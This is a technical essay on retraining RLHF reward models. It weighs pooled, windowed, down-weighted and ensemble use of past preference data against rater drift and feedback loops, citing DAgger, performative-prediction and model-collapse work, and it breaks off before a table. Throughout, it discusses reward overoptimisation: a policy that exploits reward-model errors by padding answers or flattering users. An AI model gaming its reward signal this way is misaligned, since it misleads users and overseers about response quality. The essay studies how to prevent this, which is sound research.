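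Ross and colleagues explain the difference by how much the policy influences its own data. In handwriting recognition, the policy affects its next input only through its prediction of the previous character. In Mario, when a policy gets stuck against an obstacle, most of its later data comes from that spot. A language model writes every response that raters compare, so RLHF seems closer to Mario, though a response to one prompt doesn't determine the next prompt.

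### A policy optimised against a learned model

DAgger learns a policy directly from an expert, so it has no counterpart to RLHF's reward model. Ross and Bagnell (2012) study a closer parallel in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They learn a model of how a system responds to actions, compute a policy that performs well according to the model, and run that policy on the real system.

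A model fitted once can be accurate on its training data and still lead to a bad policy. If it overrates states that are rare in the data, the optimised policy heads for those states, which is the same mechanism as overoptimisation. The bound for a model fitted once therefore contains a mismatch factor, the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a state and action to how often they appear in the training data. This factor can be arbitrarily large.

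In their iterative method, half of each round's data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations with some added noise. They fit the next model to the data from all rounds and optimise a new policy against it. The main theorem compares the policies with any alternative policy π′:

average cost of the learned policies ≤ cost of π′ + optimisation error + c · H · (model error + average regret).

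c measures how well the exploration data cover what π′ does, and H depends on the range of costs and the time horizon. The model error is the error of the best single model on the data from all rounds. The mismatch factor for the learned policies no longer appears, because each round tests the model on the states that round's policy reaches. Other no-regret methods would give the same kind of guarantee, so the theorem supports pooling as one good way to use past data, but not the only one.

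The theorem implies that either the method finds policies that do well or no model in the class fits the combined data. Ross and Bagnell point out that in the second case the developers need a better class of model.

They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state. In one task the helicopter had to hover, and each round added 100 observations. The method outperformed fitting a model to exploration data alone for every exploration distribution they tried. It also did well when they delayed the controls by one step, even though the linear model could not represent the delay. So pooled training can work with a misspecified model, at least when the task keeps the system close to a single state.

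Pooling alone was not enough. An older method by Abbeel and Ng also fits each model to all the data so far, but uses expert demonstrations only in the first round. Its results improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further demonstrations: as data from the learned policies accumulate, the demonstrations become too small a share to influence the fit. Because this method and the fixed-data baseline both keep all their data, the experiments don't measure the effect of discarding old data.

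### From helicopter models to reward models

A similar guarantee holds for reward models under stronger assumptions. Let u(π) be the average true quality of a policy's responses. Suppose π is the best policy for reward model r under the penalised objective. By r's scores, π can trail another policy π′ by at most τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀). Any further shortfall must come from errors in r, so

u(π′) − u(π) ≤ τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀) + E,

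where E is the average error in r's score difference between a response from π and a response from π′. If one reward model predicts the comparisons of all rounds well, and regret is low, then E is small on average over the rounds.

The main advantage of this argument over the convergence theorem for latest-only training is that it requires no limit on how sharply the policy reacts to a change in the reward model. A lower τ even tightens the first term. The policy can shift to any responses between rounds, as long as the next comparisons include them.

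The guarantee also depends on which responses are compared. E concerns pairs with one response from π and one from π′, whereas the loop described earlier draws both responses from the current policy. Such pairs show which of the policy's own responses are better, but not whether a different kind of response would beat them all. To obtain the guarantee, developers would have to compare some current responses with reference responses, such as good human-written answers, in every round. These pairs would serve the same purpose as the exploration data in the helicopter experiments.

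Even then, a low log loss only loosely limits the error in the scores. If the average log loss is 0.02 above the lowest value any predictor could reach, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 10 percentage points on average. But where scores differ by up to three points, an error of that size can mean a score error of about 1.2 points.

The guarantee covers the average round, and therefore the best one, but not necessarily the last. Developers who want to rely on it have to keep the policies from all rounds and ask raters to compare them. Ross and Bagnell found that the last policy often did as well as the best. They also proved that it performs close to the average if the policies' behaviour converges, which pooling alone doesn't ensure.

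### When old comparisons hold the fit back

Low regret means only that pooled training does nearly as well as the best single model, which may itself be bad. In the length example, the best straight line for equal amounts of early and late data is flat, so it gives every response the same score, and pooled training approaches this result. Supporters of pooled training can reply that developers can at least see the high loss on the pooled data and learn from it that they need a more flexible reward model. Latest-only training can hide the problem by fitting each round well. The reply fails if no affordable reward model fits all the rounds, or if the raters' judgements have changed.

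Old comparisons also dilute the newest ones, which make up only a tenth of the pooled data by round 10. This matters where old and new comparisons push the same parameter in different directions. If the newly discovered flaw is flattery and the earlier rounds contain none, their pairs have no effect on the weight b, and the newest tenth determines it almost alone. But in a large network, many features share parameters, so some interference is likely even between unrelated flaws.

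The regret bound is also less informative for short sequences, and developers may run only a few rounds. With G = μ = 1, the halved bound after four rounds is 0.30 per round, which may exceed the difference between a good reward model and a poor one. The forgetting argument needs only three rounds, but unlike the regret bound, which is proved, it relies on an assumption about unseen flaws.

Regret can also be the wrong measure. Suppose the loss is (φ + 1)² for five rounds and (φ − 1)² for the next five, and both rules start from −1. Latest-only training has a loss of 4 in the round when the change comes and no loss afterwards. Follow-the-leader has a total loss of 11.6 because it still fits the old rounds after the change. The best single model has a total loss of 10, so follow-the-leader has a low regret of 1.6 but still does far worse than latest-only training. A permanent change in what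 raters want would produce this pattern, while flaws that disappear and return produce the alternating one. Developers can tell a change in judgement from a change in the responses by asking current raters to judge a sample of the old pairs again.

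## The case for keeping part of the past data

Two reasons to keep only some of the old comparisons are that training on all of them gets expensive and that some of their labels may no longer be right.

With n new comparisons a round, latest-only training processes nN comparisons over N rounds, and pooled training processes nN(N+1)/2. Over ten rounds, these come to the 10n and 55n given earlier, while training on a window of the last three rounds comes to 27n. Saving compute is a weak reason to drop data when there are only a few rounds. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each and trained every reward model for five passes, which comes to 50,000 comparisons for pooled training and 20,000 for latest-only training. After 100 rounds, however, pooled training would have processed about 50 times as many comparisons as latest-only training.

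### How old labels become wrong

A change in the guidelines can make an old label wrong. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ad review at Tencent. New rules restrict ads that exploit parents' anxiety about school, such as one promising six years of elementary school maths in 15 days. Some ads in the archive were approved under the old rules but break the new ones. These are yes-or-no labels on ads, but a new instruction to prefer shorter answers would make old comparisons of responses wrong in the same way.

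To measure the effect of a policy change, Pinterest has experts relabel a fixed set of items under the new policy and looks at which labels flip, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). The same check would work for old preference comparisons.

Raters' standards can also change without new instructions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They compared votes on the same pair of models over time, using only models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. It rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network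 address, so a changing pool of voters does not explain the increase. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote than those who arrived earlier.

The choice between the two answers was much more stable. Among 2024 votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points over 7.4 months. A Bradley–Terry reward model trains on these choices, so the drift gives developers little reason to discard old comparisons, but it does matter if they also train on labels such as "acceptable" or on scores out of ten. The evidence has gaps, though. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months of the data, when votes were few, and changes that cancel out could leave the total steady. The voters also wrote new prompts each time, so they didn't rejudge the same responses.

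Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, with a median gap of 23 days. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. The weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria didn't change significantly. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but after correction for each researcher's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval (−0.77 to 0.45) too wide to show whether the tuning helped.

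### Telling drift from noise

A rater's answer can change even when their preference hasn't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. But a rater with a constant 80% chance of choosing response A would also repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Old labels help average out noise in people's answers, but they mislead after a real change in preferences, so it matters why answers change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found signs of both noise and real change in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to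 a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, more often on hard pairs. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues conclude that giving recent choices extra weight suits cases where people have really changed their minds, while methods built to tolerate noisy labels suit cases where choices vary at random. They also found that one can rarely tell these cases apart from the choices alone. Developers can still compare how often labels flip between rounds with how often they flip within a single round. If the two rates are about the same, the old labels are probably still good.

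Some changes in labelling coincide with the collection rounds. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked items from research papers as annoying or not. One annotator's share of items marked annoying rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, but was flat within each batch. If an AI model does the labelling, a software update can have a similar effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the AI judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items with human labels. Because the items stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the judge.

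### How many rounds to keep

A simple calculation shows how noise and drift trade off. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the quantity to estimate moves by δ in the same direction every round, and one round's comparisons estimate it with variance v. Averaging the last τ rounds cuts the variance to v/τ. But the average comparison is then (τ − 1)/2 rounds old, so the estimate lags by δ(τ − 1)/2. The expected squared error is about

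v/τ + (δ(τ − 1)/2)².

The table sets v = 1, which makes δ the movement per round in units of one round's standard error.

| Rounds kept | Error, δ = 0 | Error, δ = 0.1 | Error, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 5.16 |

The best window is two rounds when δ is 0.5 and six when δ is 0.1. With no drift, keeping all the data is best. Keeping only the latest round beats keeping two only if the target moves quickly, with δ above √2 (about 1.41).

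Suppose a developer collects 1,000 votes a month on one kind of pair. The share of "both are bad" votes then has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the Chatbot Arena rise of 1.71 points a month gives a δ of 1.44, just high enough that using only the latest month is best. The share of votes that the stronger model wins has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even at the edge of the interval that Chen and colleagues report, this share changes by only 0.26 points a month, which gives a δ of 0.17 and a best window of four months. If the change is zero, their central estimate, the developer should keep every month.

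A reward model estimates many quantities, and a single window can't suit all of them. Raters may dislike padding as much as ever while their taste in length changes. Estimates for rare kinds of response are noisier, which favours a longer window for them. If the 1,000 monthly votes covered ten kinds of pair that each needed its own estimate, the best window for "both are bad" would be three months instead of one.

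The target can also move even when raters are perfectly consistent. In the length example, the slope of the best straight line went from +2 to −2 because the responses had changed. For a misspecified reward model, δ therefore depends partly on how far the policy moves in each round.

### Choosing which comparisons to keep

A fixed window is the simplest method, but it eventually loses all evidence of a flaw that has disappeared. If padding appears only in round 2, a three-round window contains no padded responses by round 5. A window also handles a sudden change in the guidelines poorly, because it mixes old and new labels for several rounds, then starts to drop labels that are still valid.

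With equal sampling, a training set of 1,000 comparisons in round 10 contains 100 from each round. If 42% of round 2's comparisons pair a padded response with an unpadded one, as in the earlier example, the sample includes about 42 of those pairs. However, the developers leave out 900 of the 1,000 new comparisons they have just paid for. In the calculation above, equal sampling has the noise of a single round and the lag of pooled training, so it never does better than latest-only training on a quantity that can be estimated equally well from every round. It helps only with qualities that show up in some rounds and not in others.

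Giving older comparisons less weight avoids a sharp cut-off between kept and discarded data. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) multiply the log loss of a comparison collected at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in 13 to 14 time steps. They apply this weighting to direct preference optimisation, but it also works for a separate reward model.

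One experiment simulated drift by having one reward model label the data up to a certain step and another, with different preferences, label the rest. If the change comes at step 81 of 100, the new preferences account for 20% of the comparisons, but down-weighting older data with γ = 0.95 gives them about 65% of the total weight. When the change was recent and affected most labels, down-weighting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than equal weighting. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences change, made little difference.

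In a smaller synthetic test, a sliding window eventually reached about the same accuracy as down-weighting but needed more training steps. The calculation above also gives nearly identical results for the two methods. With δ = 0.1 and a long history, the best decay rate is about 0.72 per round, and its error is 0.23, the same as for the six-round window. Choosing γ is the harder problem. In one experiment, Son and colleagues set it using the date of the change, which developers would first have to detect. Down-weighting also saves computation only if developers drop comparisons whose weight has become negligible.

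In replay, developers keep training the previous round's reward model on the new comparisons and mix in a small share of old ones to limit forgetting. If developers add one old comparison for every ten new ones, ten rounds of 1,000 new comparisons use 10,900 in total, compared with 10,000 when training only on the latest data. But a small share includes few examples of each old flaw. If the 100 old comparisons in round 10 come equally from the nine earlier rounds, only about five of them show the difference between padded and unpadded responses. The rest of what the model learned about padding has to be preserved in its existing weights. Those weights may also preserve errors that the policy has already learned to exploit, which retraining from the original checkpoint would avoid.

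Developers could instead select the most informative old comparisons. For the log loss, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first response. A comparison with p = 50% has about five times as much information as one with p = 95%, if the responses differ equally in other respects. However, raters are least consistent on the most informative comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on pairs where people found one response "much better", because their weaker preferences were too unstable.

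Selecting by the size of the loss is riskier. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the reward model predicts exactly that. Votes for B have a loss of 0.92 and votes for A a loss of 0.51, so a rule that keeps the labels with the highest loss would keep only votes for B. It would also favour outdated labels, since these contradict a model trained on current preferences.

Developers can also keep the old responses and replace their labels. Ji and colleagues use AI models to relabel old ads. One model argues that an ad breaks the new rules, another defends it, and a third decides. Developers of a reward model could ask current raters to judge old pairs again. Relabelling preserves the evidence about old flaws without the old standards, but it uses part of the labelling budget.

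### Keeping old reward models instead

Developers can also discard old comparisons and keep the reward models trained on them. Each reward model then trains on a single round, so this approach processes the same number of comparisons as latest-only training. Developers then have to decide how to combine the models' scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to combine the scores from several reward models: take the mean, take the lowest score, or take the mean minus λ times the variance. The following made-up scores, with λ = 0.5, show how the three differ. In this example, round 2's reward model has learned to penalise padding, and round 3's has learned to penalise flattery.

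| Response | Round 2's model | Round 3's model | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flattering | 3 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.38 |

A policy trained on the mean would learn to flatter, because one model's large error outweighs the other's correct score. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean offers no protection when a single model overrates a response. The minimum and the variance penalty both favour the clean response. The drawback of the minimum is that a low score from any one old model decides the result, even if round 1's model, for example, underrates a good new kind of response or reflects standards that raters have since given up.

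The minimum also depends on an arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores. Comparisons can't determine this constant, but it can change which model gives the lowest score. In the length example, the early model's score is 2x and the later one's is c − 2x, where x is the length in units of 200 words and c is arbitrary. With c = 6, the minimum peaks at 300 words, which is the right length. With c = 0, it falls with every added word, so the policy shortens its responses. Developers could shift the scores so that both models give a reference response the same score, but the minimum would then peak at that response's length, whether or not that length was right.

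The variance penalty can also discourage responses that the newest comparisons have shown to be good. Coste and colleagues trained all their models on the same data with different random seeds, so disagreement was a sign of uncertainty. Models from different rounds may disagree because the raters changed or because the older models were not trained on the newer kinds of responses.

All three methods require every stored model to score each response while the policy trains. Wolf and colleagues also describe a cheaper alternative, which averages the models' parameters into a single reward model:

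φ = (φ₁ + … + φₖ)/k.

If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs, and has the same weakness. For whole networks, averaging is likely to work only if the parameters are close together, which is more plausible when all the models started from the same checkpoint. The newest of k models gets a weight of only 1/k, so the average also responds more slowly to new comparisons with each round. Developers can have raters relabel old comparisons, but they have no similar way to update the judgements stored in an old reward model.

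## Whether past data help repeated retraining converge

The convergence theorem for latest-only training concerns how close the model gets to a stable point, whereas the regret bound for pooled training limits the total loss the models accumulate during retraining. A fair comparison of the two rules requires knowing whether retraining converges under each and how long it takes.

### A model that moves its own target

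A small example, which is an illustrative calculation and not a published result, can be solved exactly. A model estimates the mean of its data with a single parameter θ, and deploying the model changes that mean to a + sθ. The feedback s is positive if the mean moves in the same direction as θ and negative if it moves in the opposite direction. Under squared loss, the best fit to a dataset is its average, so the estimate and the mean agree at the stable point a/(1 − s).

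If the model is a distance e from the stable point, the data it leads to lie s · e from that point on average.

- Latest-only training moves the model to s · e. Each round multiplies the error by s, so the loop converges only if s is between −1 and 1.
- Under pooled training, the newest of t rounds makes up 1/t of the data. Refitting therefore moves the model only 1/t of the way to where latest-only training would put it, which multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − s)/t. The error goes to zero for every s below 1, but only in proportion to t^−(1−s).
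- Averaging the last n rounds converges for s between −n and 1. With n = 2 and s = −2, each error is minus the sum of the previous two, so the errors can repeat 1, 1, −2 forever.

The table starts from an error of 1.

| Refits | Latest-only, s = −1.5 | Last two rounds, s = −1.5 | Pooled, s = −1.5 | Latest-only, s = 0.9 | Last two rounds, s = 0.9 | Pooled, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
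| 2 | 2.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −3.38 | 0.84 | 0.063 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 5.06 | −0.91 | 0.023 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 5 | −7.59 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Past data reduce overshooting, but they also slow steady progress. At s = 0.5, latest-only training needs 7 rounds to cut the error to a hundredth of its initial size, while pooled training needs about 3,200. At s = 0.9, latest-only training needs 44 rounds and pooled training needs more than 10¹⁹. If s is above 1, the model moves away from the stable point under all of these rules, and pooling only slows this movement.

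In this example, the ratio in the theorem for latest-only training is |s|, so the theorem gives the same guarantee at s = 0.9 and s = −0.9. But after five rounds at s = −0.9, the absolute error is 0.59 with latest-only training and 0.005 with pooled training.

### The sign of the feedback in a reward model

Overoptimisation suggests negative feedback. A reward model gives some feature too much weight, the policy produces more of it, raters mark it down, and the next fit gives it less weight. Positive feedback is also possible, for example if raters come to expect headings because every response now has them. If raters are consistent and the reward model can represent their preferences, the best fit doesn't depend on which responses they rate, so s is zero.

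The length example, in which a straight-line reward model scores answers whose quality peaks at 300 words, has negative feedback. If every policy starts from π₀, the slope behaves exactly like θ above, with s = −0.08/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. At τ = 0.04, the feedback is −2. Latest-only training takes the average length from 100 words to 500, and the next refit implies a negative length. Pooled training goes from 500 back to 100, then to 233, where it stays. Latest-only training could converge only with a penalty strong enough to keep the average below 200 words, so pooling here lets developers weaken the penalty and settle closer to 300.

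Strong feedback still makes the error swing widely before it disappears. At s = −8, the pooled errors are 1, −8, 28, −56, 70, −56, 28, −8, 1 and then 0. Developers who stop after four rounds end up with the largest error, 70 times the initial one. PPO with a very small τ may well produce feedback this strong.

Developers could estimate the sign from their own data by fitting a separate reward model to each round's comparisons and checking whether a feature gets a lower weight after rounds in which the deployed reward model gave it a higher one. Four rounds allow only a rough estimate, but a weight that reverses direction each round is a clear enough warning of overshooting.

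### Affine risk minimisers

Khorsandi and colleagues study a general family of rules that reuse past data, which they call affine risk minimisers. In round t the developers refit the model to the mixture

Dₜ = α₀D(φ₀) + α₁D(φ₁) + … , with the weights α summing to 1,

where D(φᵢ) is the distribution that the i-th model brought about. Latest-only training, fixed windows and pooled training with equal rounds are all members of the family, and so are rules with negative weights.

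None of these rules changes which models are stable. If the model has stayed the same throughout the window, all the distributions in the mixture are identical, so refitting to the mixture is the same as refitting to the newest data. The proof covers fixed windows. Under pooled training, the early rounds stay in the mixture but their share shrinks toward zero, so a loop that converges still ends at one of the same points, provided the data change smoothly with the model. Past data therefore cannot fix a bad stable point, such as the one in the example where retraining converges to the worst model available. If there are several stable points, though, the data rule may affect which one the loop reaches.

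Khorsandi and colleagues' main result concerns training on the average of the last two rounds of data. It builds on the condition that Mofakhami and colleagues proved for neural networks, with one constant removed. The resulting ratio is R = √ε · M/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model's predictions, M is the largest gradient and γ is the curvature of the loss. Training on only the latest round converges if R is below 1. Khorsandi and colleagues state that with two rounds of data, no refit moves the model by more than (√3/2) · R times the larger of the previous two moves. Training would then converge for R below 2/√3, about 1.155.

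The published proof does not establish that training on two rounds of data widens the range of R for which retraining converges, because one of its terms is too small. The proof bounds how far the training mixture shifts between rounds when no recent refit moved the model by more than m. For two rounds, it adds ¼m² and ½m² (omitting a common factor) and takes the square root, which gives a factor of √3/2. But the ¼m² is meant to bound one eighth of the squared distance between models two rounds apart. That distance can be 2m, so the term should be ½m². The sum is then m², the factor is 1, and the condition is R below 1, the same as for latest-only training. A different proof may still show that two rounds widen the range.

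The same formula covers longer windows. As published, it gives the widest proven range for convergence with two rounds, the same range as latest-only training with five, and a narrower range with more than five. With the corrected term, every window longer than two rounds has a narrower proven range than latest-only training. These limits come from the proof technique and may not be limits of the rules themselves. In the linear example, training with a longer window converges under stronger negative feedback. A condition on R alone can't show this because R doesn't distinguish negative from positive feedback. The case that Khorsandi and colleagues use to show latest-only training failing above R = 1 has positive feedback, which pushes the model to the edge of its permitted range and would still do so if two rounds were averaged.

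### How much past data could help at best

Khorsandi and colleagues also prove a limit on every rule in the family, under the original assumptions of the convergence theorem. Here R is the ratio in that theorem, εβ/γ. For some problems, no choice of weights can shrink the error faster than (R/2)ᵗ, while latest-only training guarantees a rate of Rᵗ.

In one constructed problem with many parameters, each round's data reveal one new parameter. The newest model affects the next parameter in the sequence, which affects the one after it only in a later round. Reweighting old data cannot reveal parameters that no round has reached, so those parameters still contribute to the error.

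Their construction implies a tighter limit than the one they state. Each parameter of the stable model is R/(2 − R) times the previous one, so the undiscovered remainder is multiplied by that factor each round. At R = 0.9 the factor is 0.82, compared with 0.45 in the stated limit and 0.90 for training on only the latest data. In the worst case, then, the best possible use of past data gives a modest improvement when feedback is strong, which is when developers would most want one.

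The paper also analyses a rule that trains on the newest data but adds a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the previous model. Its guaranteed rate is (εβ + λ)/(γ + λ), which is no better than without the penalty. This worst-case rate again does not distinguish between positive and negative s, which behave differently in the linear example. There, the penalty makes each refit multiply the error by (s + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is −0.25 at s = −1.5, where latest-only training diverges without the penalty, and 0.95 at s = 0.9, where the penalty slows progress. So developers can damp overshooting without keeping old comparisons, but they would lose the evidence about earlier flaws that those comparisons contain.

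### The credit-scoring experiment

Khorsandi and colleagues tested five windows in a simulation built on a real credit dataset: the latest round, the last two, the last four, the most recent half and all rounds. The model predicts which applicants will default. Applicants with a high predicted risk are more likely to redraw the features they can change, so each model alters the next round's data. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the results are averages over 500 runs.

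Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved what the paper calls the loss shift, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Longer windows reduced the loss shift further, but by diminishing amounts, and using half the rounds gave almost the same result as using all of them.

The loss shift compares the model's loss on the data just before its deployment with its loss on the data just after. Khorsandi and colleagues read a smaller shift as faster convergence. But a model that moves less also changes its data less, so pooling can score better on this measure even where it slows convergence. In the linear example, after five refits at s = 0.9, the loss shift is 0.0021 for pooled training and 0.0035 for latest-only training, yet the pooled model is farther from the stable point, at a distance of 0.79 compared with 0.59.

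The paper's plot of the loss itself, measured on each model's own data, avoids this problem. Longer windows made the loss oscillate less but sometimes raised it along the way. By round 50, all five rules had reached nearly the same loss. In a second simulation, two ride-sharing firms set prices at 11 places in Boston, and each firm's prices affected demand for both. Past data again reduced the oscillations but made results worse at the start, because the firms' first prices were random. Both experiments fit the linear example with negative feedback, in which averaging reduces overshooting without changing where the loop ends up.

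### The last model under pooled training

In *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, Cheng and Boots (2018) study the final policy produced by a family of pooled-training methods that includes DAgger. The usual guarantee for these methods doesn't cover the final policy, but many developers use that policy anyway, reasoning that it has learned from the most data.

Cheng and Boots show that the last policy can be the worst. In their two-step control problem, a policy is a single number x with cost 81x², so the best policy is x = 0. The situation at the second step depends on ten times the policy's first action, which makes this the linear example with s = 10. Starting from x = 1, pooled training gives x = 10, 55 and then 220, and the cost rises from 81 to almost 4 million. Latest-only training would reach x = 1,000 by the same round, so pooling slows the failure but doesn't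 prevent it.

Whether the last policy is good depends on a stability constant: how strongly the training gradient reacts to a change in the policy that collects the data, divided by the curvature of the loss. This is the same ratio R as in the theorem for latest-only training. If R is below 1, pooled training converges, and the excess loss of the last policy after N rounds is at most

(R · e^(1−R) · G)²/(2α) · N^(−2(1−R)),

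where G limits the gradient, α is the curvature and the e is Euler's number. Their example proves that no general bound can shrink faster with N. So both rules have a guarantee for R below 1, but the error shrinks geometrically under latest-only training and only as a power of the number of rounds under pooled training. The worst case for pooling is again positive feedback.

To make the last policy converge, Cheng and Boots propose adding a regulariser, such as a fixed weight on the expert's demonstrations. If the regulariser has weight λ relative to the rest of the loss, R falls to R/(1 + λ), so any λ above R − 1 is enough. At R = 1.5, the fixed data need just over a third of the total weight.

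For reward models, the counterpart would be a set of reference comparisons whose responses don't depend on the current policy, kept at a constant weight in every round. This also stabilises latest-only training, without the slow convergence of a growing pool. But it moves the stable point, because the reference data stay in the mixture. In the linear example with a = 1 and s = −1.5, the stable point is 0.40. Adding a reference set that averages 1, with the same weight as the new data, moves it to 0.57. The reference comparisons therefore need to be correct for the responses developers care about, or the reward model needs to be flexible enough to fit both sets.

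### Why low regret allows slow convergence

Pooled training has low regret whenever the losses are curved and have bounded gradients, even if it converges very slowly. For R = 0.9 and N = 100, Cheng and Boots's bounds, in units of G²/(2α), are 0.056 on average regret and 0.39 on the last policy's excess loss.

Regret can be low while the model is still far from the stable point, because regret compares the loop's models with the best single model on the data the loop produced. At s = 0.9, a model that is 1 away from the stable point produces data whose mean is 0.9 away, so its estimate is off by only 0.1 and its squared loss above the unavoidable noise is 0.01. The best single model in hindsight is scored on the same slowly moving data, so it does little better. After 100 rounds of pooled training, total regret is about 0.03, or 0.0003 per round, but the model is still at 59% of its initial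 distance from the stable point.

Regret can stay low even while the loop produces the highest possible loss. Suppose s = 10 again, but the model is restricted to values between −1 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Training on the pooled data moves the model to 1 and keeps it there. The data then average 10, so the loss is 81 in every round from then on. No other permitted model would have done better on those data, and total regret never exceeds 4.25. If the developers had deployed a model at 0, however, the data would have averaged 0 and there would have been no loss. Regret doesn't account for how a different model would have changed the data.

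Developers therefore can't infer from low regret that the next round will leave the reward model unchanged. To find out, they would have to track how much its scores for a fixed set of responses change from round to round.

### Small samples

Khorsandi and colleagues assume that developers see each round's full distribution. With a limited number of comparisons, training on only the latest data never fully converges, even when feedback is weak, because every refit adds new sampling error.

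In the linear example, let v be the sampling variance of one round's average. Under latest-only training, the variance of the error approaches v/(1 − s²), which is v with no feedback and 5.3v at s = 0.9 or −0.9. Pooled training averages the noise over the rounds. At s = −0.9, its error variance after four refits is about 0.1v, compared with 3.0v for latest-only training. With positive feedback, pooling reduces the noise but keeps more of the initial error, so the better rule depends on which is larger.

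Cheng and Boots also prove a finite-sample version of their theorem. Their bound includes a constant error if every round has the same number of samples, but this error goes away if developers collect more samples in later rounds. The need for more samples may be a limit of the proof, because in the linear example the noise in pooled training averages out even when the number of samples per round stays the same.

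Samples can also mislead if the people who provide them react to the model. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse models that developers retrain on a reacting sample and then release to a wider population. In the worst case, the sample shifts to fit the predictions while the population shifts against them. Their bounds loosen as the model changes more of the population, and they illustrate this with German data on job training for the unemployed. They retrain on current data only, so their results don't favour either keeping or discarding earlier data. But the results imply that retraining can appear to have converged on a fixed panel of raters while the model is still wrong about other users.

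### When the effects of earlier models persist

All these results assume that a given model always leads to the same data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the environment depend on both the deployed policy and the environment's previous state. This happens, for example, when the users of a chatbot take time to adjust to a new version. Data collected right after a deployment then partly reflect the old version.

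One solution is to deploy the same policy several times before retraining, so that the environment has time to adjust to it. Rank and colleagues propose a method that trains on samples from several of these deployments instead of only the last. It helps more when the environment depends more strongly on its past, which they measure with a number ε between 0 and 1. With five deployments per policy, their bound on the samples needed per deployment can be as low as about 24% of the bound for training on only the last deployment at ε = 0.9, 52% at ε = 0.5 and 90% at ε = 0.1. In their simulations, the method converged faster than both retraining after every deployment and waiting without reusing samples, and it found better policies.

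However, the saving comes from deploying one policy repeatedly. In RLHF, this would correspond to collecting several batches of comparisons from the same policy, then retraining the reward model on all of them. The saving doesn't imply that comparisons from earlier policies help.

An RLHF loop also depends on its past if each round's policy continues from the previous one. A growing pool can then perform badly, as the length example with the stronger penalty (τ = 0.16) shows when continued beyond six rounds. With pooled training, responses reach 404 words in round 7, drop below the best length of 300 in round 15 and are at 238 words by round 20. The pooled comparisons lag behind the current responses, so the reward model keeps favoring longer answers well after they are too long, and later favors shorter ones when they are already too short. The lag is much smaller with a window of the last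 three rounds, where lengths peak at 345 words in round 4 and stay within 10 words of the best length from round 7 onward.

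## Whether the model-collapse results apply to reward models

Research on model collapse also compares keeping old data with replacing it, but in that research each new model trains on text or images that earlier models generated. Errors can grow with each generation of models, and keeping the old data largely prevents this. How far these results apply to preference comparisons depends mainly on whether people or models supply the labels.

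### Training on generated stories, molecules and faces

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each later round, the latest model generated as many new stories as the original collection contained. They then trained a newly initialised model on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far, including the originals. These two options correspond to latest-only and pooled training, respectively.

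The table gives the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. To control for the amount of data, the last column uses as many stories from the latest model as there are in the pooled collection.

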